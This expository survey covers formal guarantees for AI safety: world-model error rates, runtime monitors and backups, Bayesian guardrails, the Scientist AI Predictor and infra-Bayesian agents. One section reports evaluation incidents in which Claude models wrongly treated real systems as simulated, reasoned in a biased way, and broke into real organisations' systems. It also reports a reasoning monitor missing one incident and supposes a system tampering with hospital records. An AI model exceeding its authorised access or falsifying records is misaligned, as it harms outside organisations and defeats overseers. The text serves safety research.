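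A hospital robot, for example, might be required never to be moving when it touches someone. It travels at 1 metre per second and can stop in one second, covering half a metre. If the model allows people to walk in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, the robot must brake whenever someone comes within 2.5 metres, but it does not have to predict where anyone will go.

The guarantee now depends on people staying within the assumed speed limit. If a child runs at the robot at 4 metres per second from 2.5 metres away, they collide after about half a second, when the robot is still moving at almost half its normal speed. A limit of 13 metres per second, faster than any sprinter, would cover the child. But the robot would then have to stop whenever anyone was within 13.5 metres, so it would hardly ever move in a busy corridor.

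Speed is easy to bound, but one reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could soundly overapproximate human psychology to prove that an AI system will not manipulate the people who read its output. If the overapproximation includes everything a person might be talked into, very little will pass the verifier.

Ammann suggests restricting what the system can communicate. If the verifier accepts only an answer that is provably correct and provably the only correct one, the system can choose only whether to give it, which conveys one bit of information. This would work for a request for the prime factors of a number. A grid, however, has many acceptable schedules, and a system that can pick any of 1,000 can convey about 10 bits each time. Another reader proposed assuming that people are safe if the system sends them fewer than some total number of bits, but conceded that nobody knows the right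 number and that the timing of answers could carry extra information.

The approach suits domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann accepts that it does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do.

### What a given rate of error does to a proof

Critics often object that no model matches the world exactly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer with a small calculation. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, and someone has proved that a policy is safe over those steps relative to the model. Then the policy should be safe in the real world with probability at least

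$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

The formula treats every error as a disaster, so the real risk may be much lower. If the model is a set of possibilities, it is wrong when something outside the set happens. If the model assigns probabilities, $\epsilon$ can be the largest share of probability that it places on the wrong next states, which is the same kind of error that the simulation lemma covers.

| Error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
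|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 0.00005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.990 |

The guarantee weakens smoothly as $\epsilon$ grows, but exponentially with time. At one step per second, the grid controller takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. Over that many steps, the proof guarantees essentially nothing if the model is right 99.9% of the time at each step, and guaranteeing 99% safety requires an error rate of about one in a million per step.

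Establishing an upper bound of one in a million on that rate, by the interval method used for the ledge-walking robot's shield, takes about 3.7 million test steps without an error, or six weeks at one step per second. But an operator who ran the controller for those six weeks without an accident could draw much the same conclusion without a proof. The proof adds something when the evidence for the model comes from elsewhere, such as established physics or years of data from other grids. Dalrymple and colleagues expect some benefit of this kind from reusing specifications, which would let developers verify each new AI system at much lower cost.

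The formula also requires $\epsilon$ to hold at each step given that the model has been right at every earlier step, not just on average. Suppose that every run of 1,000 steps contains exactly one error, equally likely to fall at any step. The error rate per step is 0.001, but no run is free of error, so the guaranteed safety is zero, not the 0.368 that the formula gives. If instead there is a 0.1% chance that the model is wrong throughout, 99.9% of runs are free of error however long they last. Structural mistakes are often more like the second case, since a model that omits sagging lines is wrong on every hot day. To estimate that risk, the designer has to judge how likely the model is to omit something important, and past accuracy on cool days is little help.

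### Why planning brings out a model's errors

The rate of error also depends on how plans are chosen. Suppose each grid schedule has a 0.1% chance of involving a hazard that the model overlooks, and that skipping the precaution against this hazard makes the schedule cheaper than every safe one. A schedule chosen at random then has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. If a planner instead picks the cheapest of 1,000 schedules, and the errors are independent, the chance that its pick is dangerous is 63%. With 10,000 schedules, it is over 99.99%.

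The verifier does not prevent this, because it rejects only schedules that are dangerous according to the model, and the model wrongly classifies these as safe. A more capable planner makes the problem worse, since it can search more schedules.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same mechanism in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models. Errors accumulate over simulated sequences of events, and optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The planner's search determines which parts of the model matter most, so average accuracy is a poor guide to safety.

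A designer can reduce the problem by measuring the model's errors on the schedules that the planner actually selects. Dalrymple and colleagues also exclude specifications that reward ever more of some quantity, because a system that can fully satisfy its specification gains nothing by pushing further. That helps with the safety rules, but the grid's operator will still want the cheapest schedule that passes them. A truly conservative model would remove the danger, because its errors would only make electricity more expensive and would never cause an unsafe schedule to be classified as safe.

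### Monitors, backups and short horizons

Because the world model may be wrong, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend checking it against observations while the system runs. If the observations don't match the model, a backup takes over. A self-driving car cannot switch off on a motorway, so its backup must be able to bring it to a safe stop. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the backup satisfy a smaller set of safety rules and depend on weaker assumptions about the surroundings, which makes it less likely to fail when the main system does.

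Ammann describes one such design, the black-box simplex architecture. The verifier looks a couple of steps ahead and checks that the simpler controller could still recover from wherever the advanced one might take the system. If not, the simpler controller takes over immediately. The verifier therefore does not have to prove that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. The look-ahead still needs a correct model, but only for a short period.

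Operators can also approve an AI system for a limited time and require new verification before it continues. With $\epsilon$ at 0.001, a run of 100 steps has a guaranteed safety of 90.5%. Ten such runs in a row have a guaranteed safety of 36.8%, the same as one run of 1,000 steps. So a shorter horizon helps only if people use the pauses to find errors in the model, or if the system would otherwise continue after a mistake.

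Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing tool, supported runtime monitoring in a reply to Ammann's post, but added that anyone who really believed in the guarantee would not need monitoring. Monitoring makes sense when a guarantee depends on a condition, because the monitor checks that condition. But the name "guaranteed safe" suggests a stronger guarantee, and one contributor who works on the approach called it a misnomer, describing the approach as one layer of defence among several.

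### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds had objected more broadly, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that a proof relative to a world model leaves the safety problem unsolved and has "just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort on direct threat modelling, listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or would not happen.

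Andrew Dickson, another critic whom Ammann quotes, points to the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but none for the landing or even against a short circuit in the computer. Dickson adds that a physical guarantee would need detailed data about the initial state of the world. Ammann replies that exact predictions need such data, but a proof that a temperature stays below a limit can start from a range of possible states.

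Hatfield-Dodds interprets Tegmark and Omohundro as proposing DNA synthesis machines that verify that each sequence they make is safe for humans, which would require knowledge of biology that nobody has. Omohundro, who also co-authored the 2024 framework, answered that the machine would only have to check each sequence against a list approved by a biosafety board. Proving that a machine does this is far more feasible, but the board would still have to determine which sequences are safe.

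Ammann proposes a different way to keep the biology manageable. To show that a virus cannot infect people, one could model each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This overapproximation would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is conservative only if the list of surface proteins is complete and the model detects every dangerous interaction. A sequence that codes for a toxin would need a separate model.

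Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because outsiders can inspect and challenge a written assumption. However, writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true, and it does not help with effects that nobody thought to write down.

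They also reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, both as probabilities and as sets of possibilities without probabilities. The guarantee is then weaker where the model is less reliable. This works for uncertainty that the model can represent, but a wider range for one quantity does not account for a missing variable, as with the wet ledge.

A third reply is that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. But a safety proof needs a model that covers every route an attacker could take to its goal, and the attacker needs an accurate model of only one. Even if an AI system contains an accurate model, people may not be able to audit it.

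Hatfield-Dodds remained unpersuaded. He complained that advocates restrict the approach to closed, well-understood domains when they discuss feasibility, but justify its importance by the need for rigorous guarantees on AI systems that exist now or will soon. He called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another participant thought this was unfair because the paper had appeared less than a year earlier and its supporters had not promised major results so soon.

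### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has backed the approach with £59 million. Dalrymple initially led its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

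In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the programme's thesis, Ammann (2026) writes that the programme changed course because AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity.

In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a strand of research on specialised AI and moved its £18 million to general tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had falsified "the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". Ammann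 has since taken over from Dalrymple as director, and ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects.

The move to software and hardware makes the modelling easier in one respect, although none of the reasons given for it is that world models proved too hard to build. People designed programming languages and processors, so they can describe exactly what each instruction should do, whereas nobody has a comparable description of a city or a human body. Formal verification has also succeeded here before. Ammann notes that an earlier American programme put formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, into real vehicles such as a manned helicopter, and that they withstood sustained attacks by expert testers.

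Even proofs about software rely on a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI system that translates a program from one language to another. The world model in this case consists of constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. They note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. A proof about a program normally assumes, for instance, that a memory cell keeps its value until the program changes it. ARIA accordingly asks its cybersecurity teams for proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions".

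Such assumptions are tested more harshly than a grid model is, because attackers look for cases where the assumptions fail. ARIA points out, in explaining its choice of field, that a defender must secure every entry point because an attacker needs only one. An assumption that holds for all but one input in a billion may be useless if an attacker can find that input.

Making proofs easier to produce will not remove this problem. Ammann expects AI agents to do much of the proving, which will leave trust resting mainly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, so people need to check those most carefully. According to the new thesis, the target may have to shift from correctness to consistency in subjects such as epidemiology and climate, where causes are uncertain. A model that is consistent with itself and with the evidence given to it may still be wrong about the world.

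Hatfield-Dodds welcomes better software security but does not really consider it an AI safety agenda, though it can be part of one. Others in the same discussion disagreed, because secure software makes it harder to steal a powerful model and harder for an untrusted model to escape its operators' control.

### A connected environment mistaken for a simulation

In 2026, a wrong model of a computing environment led to harm. Tests of an AI system's hacking skills assume that the system cannot affect anyone outside the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three tests in which this assumption was false, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth. Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments,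 which an outside company had built, were connected to the internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

These tests had no formal proof of safety, but like such a proof, they relied on an assumption about the environment. Anthropic ran the models without the cybersecurity safeguards it adds to released products, which is reasonable only if the environment is sealed. When that assumption failed, little else could stop the models. One incident happened in January, but neither Anthropic nor its partner knew of the open connection until July, when an incident at OpenAI prompted Anthropic to review about 141,000 test runs. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions either. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before testing could have exposed the mistake.

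The models had evidence against the designers' assumption but handled it differently. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model examined whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet, and stopped when it later found otherwise. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence against this. Anthropic then showed the same observations to separate copies of Mythos 5 without the earlier context, and those copies were much more likely to interpret the observations as signs of a real system.

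Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, evidence against a simulation did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A slightly better description of the environment would therefore not have been enough to stop it. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions even though, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

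Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

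## Bayesian guardrails: when the truth is outside the hypotheses considered

A Bayesian guardrail is a verifier that uses many world models instead of one. Each model, or theory, gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and Bayes' rule gives each theory a posterior probability. The guardrail blocks the action if the predicted probability of harm is above a threshold. This protects against picking the wrong theory from a list, but all the mathematical guarantees assume that the true theory is on the list.

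### The average theory and the most pessimistic one

Suppose an AI system in a hospital proposes treatments with a new drug, and a guardrail blocks any treatment with more than a 5% chance of causing a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Three theories, equally likely at the start, put that chance at 1%, 3% and 20%. After 12 patients have taken the drug without such a fall, Bayes' rule gives the theories probabilities of about 54%, 42% and 4%. The average predicted risk, weighted by these probabilities, is 2.6%, so a guardrail that uses the average approves the next dose. If the 20% theory is true, approving it is a serious mistake, yet 12 patients in a row would still escape harm about 7% of the time.

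Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom holds the correct theory, though nobody knows who. A vote can go wrong if the correct member is in the minority. But the member who predicts the most harm always predicts at least as much as the correct member, so a guardrail that follows the most pessimistic member never underestimates the risk. To avoid blocking everything because of one implausible theory, the guardrail should consider only members whose theories are still plausible. At 4%, the 20% theory is arguably still plausible, and a guardrail that follows it blocks the dose.

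### The bounds and where they need the true theory

Bengio and colleagues first consider data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. If the list of theories is countable, no two theories are identical, and the true theory $\tau^*$ has positive prior probability, then the posterior converges to $\tau^*$. The guardrail can use the theory with the highest product of plausibility and predicted harm:

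$$\tilde\tau=\arg\max_\tau\; P(\tau\mid D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

Here $D$ is the data and $x$ is the proposed action and its circumstances. Once there is enough data, $\tau^*$ is the most plausible theory, so another theory can match its product only by predicting more harm. $\tilde\tau$ therefore predicts at least as much harm as $\tau^*$. But the proof does not establish how much data is enough. After 12 patients, the product is 1.3% for the 3% theory and 0.8% for the 20% theory, so this guardrail uses the 3% theory and approves the dose.

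Data are rarely independent when an AI system's own actions influence what it observes. For the general case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Let $I^\alpha$ be the set of theories they keep. If $\alpha<\delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the following holds at all times and for all actions:

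$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau^*,D)\;\le\;\max_{\tau\in I^\alpha}P(\text{harm}\mid x,\tau,D)$$

The proof uses the fact that the true theory's posterior has probability at most $\delta$ of ever falling below $\delta$ times its prior. In the drug example each prior is 1/3, so a 95% guarantee ($\delta = 0.05$) requires $\alpha$ below about 0.017. With $\alpha$ at 0.005, all three theories remain in the set after 12 patients, and the guardrail blocks the dose.

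A simpler bound, which doesn't require the ranking, is the highest product divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. For the drug, this gives a maximum risk of 76%, which is correct but not very useful, and in other cases it exceeds 100%.

All of these results require $P(\tau^*)$ to be positive. With independent data, the posterior cannot converge to a theory that has no prior probability. In the general case, if the prior is zero, no positive $\alpha$ is small enough, and the simpler bound divides by zero. Even when the prior is positive, the designer does not know which theory is true and so has to guess how small its prior might be. A longer list of theories is more likely to include the true one, but it usually leaves each theory with a smaller prior. That requires a smaller $\alpha$, which keeps more theories in the set and blocks more actions.

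Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulation. In each episode, an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times, and a hidden pattern of ten binary digits determined how well each option paid on average. Any reward above a certain level set off an explosion that ended the episode. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and rewards low. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that uses the average. There were 1,024 equally likely patterns, so the bound gives a guarantee only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.001, which is near the end of the range where the guardrail blocked almost everything. At high values of $\alpha$, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

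Even a guardrail that used the true pattern allowed many explosions when it accepted a 10% risk per action, because 25 such actions together carry a 93% risk. The true pattern was always on the list in these tests, so they show the downside of caution but not what happens when the true pattern is missing.

### A hazard that no theory contains

Suppose 500 patients have now taken the drug, and five had a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The 1% theory has a posterior probability of about 99%, and the 3% theory has most of the rest. The next patient also takes a heart medicine that none of the 500 took, and the two drugs together cause a dangerous fall 40% of the time.

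None of the three theories has a variable for other medicines, so each predicts the same risk for this patient as for everyone else. The average prediction is 1.0%, and the most pessimistic theory in the set, with $\alpha$ still at 0.005, predicts 3%. Both are below the 5% threshold, so both guardrails approve the dose. More data from patients like the first 500 would only increase the guardrails' confidence that the dose is safe. Comparing predictions with outcomes would not reveal the problem beforehand either, because the 1% theory is exactly right about everyone treated so far.

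Bengio and colleagues note that when the true theory is missing, their convergence result for independent data can be adapted to the theories closest to it, much as in Berk's theorem. But "closest" means best at predicting the data, and the 1% theory fits the data from the 500 patients perfectly while still underestimating the next patient's risk by a factor of 40.

The designer could add a fourth theory that agrees with the 1% theory except that it predicts a 40% risk for patients on the heart medicine. Suppose its prior is 1% and the other three have priors of 33% each. The new theory and the 1% theory fit the data so far equally well, so the odds stay at 33 to 1 in favor of the 1% theory, and the new theory's posterior is about 3%. The average predicted risk for this patient rises only to about 2.2%, so a guardrail that uses the average still approves the dose, while the pessimistic guardrail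 blocks it.

The guardrail would also block the dose if the combination were harmless. If the designer adds similar theories for other medicines, the guardrail will block those combinations too, and no amount of data from patients who take the drug alone will change this. Trying the combinations would show whether they are harmful, but the guardrail prevents that. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour. In the hospital, a doctor might give both medicines in small doses under close observation. This works for hazards that a doctor can approach gradually, but some actions can't be tried on a small scale first.

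The same ambiguity affects the definition of harm. Harm could mean a dangerous fall in blood pressure or a recorded one, and the two theories make the same predictions as long as the hospital's records are accurate. A system could avoid harm under the second theory by tampering with the records. With a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are likely to stay in the set, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the first theory. After a successful attempt, however, the data would favour the second theory, which is wrong.

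### A Predictor with no stake in the outcome

A guardrail could also fail if the system that estimates the risks has goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) worry that training AI systems to imitate people or win their approval can produce goals that no designer chose. They propose a "Scientist AI" whose central component, the Predictor, only estimates probabilities.

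The Predictor's training data first go through "epistemic contextualization". If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset records that the website made this claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements count as facts. The Predictor then has to use all the evidence to estimate whether each claim is true, which should make it less likely to repeat whatever people say most often. The paper sets requirements for the contextualization step but does not provide a finished algorithm.

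Let $P_0$ be a prior over causal models of the world and $D_n$ a dataset of $n$ contextualized statements. Bayes' rule gives the posterior $P_n(\cdot)=P_0(\cdot\mid D_n)$. Nobody can compute $P_n$ exactly, so developers would train the Predictor, $Q$, to approximate it, where $Q(y\mid x)$ estimates the probability that statement $y$ is true given $x$. Training may penalise $Q$ for differing from $P_n$, but it must never reward $Q$ for what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence-invariance".

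When the system is in use, a guardrail asks $Q$ how likely a specified harm $H$ is if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if

$$\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{release})-\operatorname{logit}Q(H\mid\text{withhold})\;\ge\;\text{threshold},$$

where $\operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds. With a threshold of 1, the system would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 3%, an increase of 1.12 in log-odds. It would release one that raised the risk from 30% to 40%, an increase of only 0.44, although this adds five times as many percentage points. The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false in an emergency.

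### How likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor

Since the guardrail relies on $Q$'s own estimates, a Predictor that underestimates harm would approve its own harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. Their main theorem states that at every stage of training,

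$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous})\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Both quantities are defined by sorting all possible Predictors into bands with similar training losses, where the loss measures how far a Predictor is from $P_n$. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when Predictors are initialised at random. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply that share by within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in every band, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

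The proof takes only a few lines of algebra, so the argument depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But neural networks often repeat the same mistake in similar situations. If one misconception, such as treating flattery as harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's appendix that their estimate can break down if the harmful errors lie along directions in which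 the loss hardly changes.

$C_{\text{bad}}$ may be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harmful outcomes, so it could favour dangerous Predictors only by accident. This is a good reason to expect less danger than from training that rewards outcomes, but it does not give a value for $C_{\text{bad}}$. Neither $C_{\text{bad}}$ nor $R_{\text{shell}}$ can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors within a band during testing would refute a claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but failing to find any would not prove it.

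### Safe according to $P_n$, but not necessarily in the world

$P_n$ describes what the prior and the data support, while the true distribution, $P^*$, describes what happens in the world. The definition of a dangerous Predictor uses $P_n$, so the theorem would hold even if $P_n$ were badly wrong about the world.

Suppose $Q$ matches $P_n$ perfectly, and $P_n$ includes only the original three theories about the drug. For the patient on the heart medicine, the risk is 1% under $P_n$ but 40% under $P^*$. $Q$ outputs 1%, the guardrail approves the dose, and by the theorem's definition $Q$ is not dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call $Q$ honest because its answers are not skewed to bring about any outcome, but an honest predictor can still be mistaken. Their safety argument explicitly does not cover misuse, or harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.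 Their theorems also do not settle whether $P_n$ accounts for the relevant hazards.

They also assume that $P_n$ itself would be safe behind the guardrail over a whole period of use. Checking each answer does not guarantee this, because many small increases in risk can add up. Since $P_n$ is also used to assess safety here, this assumption can hold while the real system causes harm.

To connect $P_n$ to the world, Bengio and colleagues require that at least one causal model on the list be correct. They defend this requirement by allowing models of any length, written in natural language, mathematics or computer code, which should cover every known scientific theory. Such a list would at least include a theory about the heart medicine. They also require future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones.

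A list this general is more likely to contain the truth, but it is far too large to search. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) faced this problem with an earlier Bayesian design in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their proofs that it would reach human-level performance assume that the true environment is on its list, and they suggest listing all computable environments. They acknowledge that this makes the design "extremely intractable", since it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The Scientist AI would instead use a learned component to propose a few relevant statements for each question. If this component never proposes an interaction with the heart medicine, having the right theory on the list may not help the patient.

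### Infra-Bayesianism: hypotheses that leave some things open

Another response is to stop requiring any hypothesis to describe the whole world. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator introduced this approach in 2020 in a series of posts called *Infra-Bayesianism*. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and it is true if what happens always stays within the set. The agent values each action by its worst case:

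$$\mathbb E_\Psi[f]=\min_{\mu\in\Psi}\mathbb E_\mu[f]$$

Here $\Psi$ is the set of distributions and $f$ is the reward. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Ordinary probabilities describe fairly well how objects move when the robot pushes them. A hypothesis can describe the people in the house with a set of possibilities, as in guaranteed safe AI, and these people may change their behaviour in response to the robot's past actions.

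A robust shield and an infra-Bayesian agent both plan for the worst distribution in a set. The shield works with a single set, while the agent starts with many candidate sets and learns from experience which to rely on. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024), the agent repeatedly picks among options, each with a set of possible outcome distributions that the agent does not know in advance. Each time, an imaginary adversary picks the distribution from the chosen option's set. For certain classes of hypotheses, Kosoy proves an upper limit on the agent's regret, which is how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets.

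Appel and Kosoy extend this to tasks with many episodes. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, they prove that regret grows no faster than about $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Average regret per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, and its bound is ten times smaller with 100 times as many episodes. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the agent eventually does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees. If one true hypothesis guarantees the robot a reward of at least 0.4 per episode and another guarantees 0.6, its average reward will approach 0.6 or more.

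These results still require at least one hypothesis to be true, but this is much easier to satisfy than ordinary realizability. In the hospital, a hypothesis could put the risk at 1% for patients who take only the new drug and leave it open for those who also take something else. It would be true even if its author had never heard of the interaction with the heart medicine, though the author would still have to realise that other medicines might matter. If every hypothesis limited the risk to 3% for all patients, the truth would be outside all of them, and the worst case would again look safe enough to approve the dose. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it makes every action look equally bad, so the agent has no reason to prefer one.

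Appel and Kosoy also assume that the agent can calculate its reward correctly from what it observes. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret that grows only with $\sqrt T$. A limit on total regret also allows early mistakes, one of which could kill a patient.

### What the caution costs

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems without changing states. In one test, an agent chooses repeatedly between two options that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In a safe world, the options have no other effects. In a risky world, the 0.7 option is also a trap that occasionally loses the agent 1,000. The published results imply a 1% chance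 of this loss per choice and 100 choices per run.

The ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a prior probability to the risky world, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse of the two worlds without assigning probabilities to them. The table shows the results for agents that always pick the option with the highest value. Regret is how far an agent falls short of the best policy for someone who knows which world it is.

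| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% on risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% on risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior did badly because a 1% chance of being in a risky world lowers the expected value of the higher-reward option only from 0.7 to 0.6. The agent therefore kept choosing that option, and in most runs it fell into the trap before learning it was there. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided this without needing a prior on the risky world. In mostly safe worlds, though, its median regret was 39.6 out of a possible 40, so it gave up almost everything it could have gained from the higher-reward option.

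Whether that is a good trade depends on how common traps are. Avoiding the better option loses 0.4 per choice in a safe world and saves 9.6 in a risky one, so it is better on average if more than 4% of worlds are risky. A designer who is confident that the share is lower does better with an ordinary prior, unless the loss of 1,000 understates how bad a catastrophe is. A designer who has no idea of the share can accept the loss of 0.4 as insurance.

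Both agents had the trap among their hypotheses from the start. The badly informed Bayesian had a wrong prior, but it still considered the true hypothesis. If no hypothesis had included the trap, the infra-Bayesian agent would have had no reason to avoid the higher-reward option either.

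## Learning preferences with a wrong model of how people choose

A system with a perfect model of a drug's effects may still lack information about which side effects a patient would put up with. To learn that from the patient's behaviour, it needs a human model, which predicts what a person with a given reward function would do. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a person's reward function from their actions by searching for one under which the human model's predictions match what the person did.

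Developers of chatbots usually collect comparisons instead. People pick the better of two answers, and a neural network called a reward model learns to score answers so that the scores fit the picks. The usual human model here is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Here $r$ is the score. If people pick A over B 73% of the time, A's score must be 1 higher than B's. The formula assumes that people favour an answer only because they value it more, so if they favour A because it sounds more confident, the reward model will score answers as if people valued confidence.

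### Three models of how people choose

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares the three models of human choice behind most IRL methods. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on.

- Under the optimality model, a person takes only the best actions, so $\pi(a\mid s)>0$ only if $a$ has the highest $Q^*(s,a)$ of all the actions available.
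- Under Boltzmann rationality, a person can take any action but takes better ones more often: $\pi(a\mid s)=e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}/\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}$. A higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes.
- Under the maximum-causal-entropy model, a person maximises $\mathbb E\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\left(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H(\pi(s_t))\right)\right]$. The entropy $H$ is highest when the person chooses evenly among all actions, and $\alpha$ sets how much this randomness counts.

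The Bradley-Terry formula is Boltzmann rationality with two options and $\beta=1$.

The last two models look alike but can make very different predictions. Suppose one door leads to a prize worth 1, and another leads to a room with ten prizes worth 0.9 each, of which the person may take one. Ignoring discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta=1$ picks the first door 52% of the time. A maximum-entropy person with $\alpha=1$ picks the second door 90% of the time, because the model treats having more options as a benefit in itself. A learner that assumed the wrong model would misjudge how much the person values the prizes.

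### One behaviour, many explanations

Suppose Maya drives past a gym every evening and never stops. Each row of this table explains her behaviour completely.

| What Maya wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To rest at home | She picks whatever serves her wants best |
| To get fit | She gives too much weight to the next hour |
| Nothing in particular | She acts from habit and would do the same whatever she wanted |
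| To avoid resting at home | She reliably picks whatever serves her wants worst |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between wants and behaviour a planner. A planner $p$ turns a reward function $R$ into a policy $p(R)$, and it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy, because a planner can output the same policy whatever the reward. Watching Maya for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even if the learner knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

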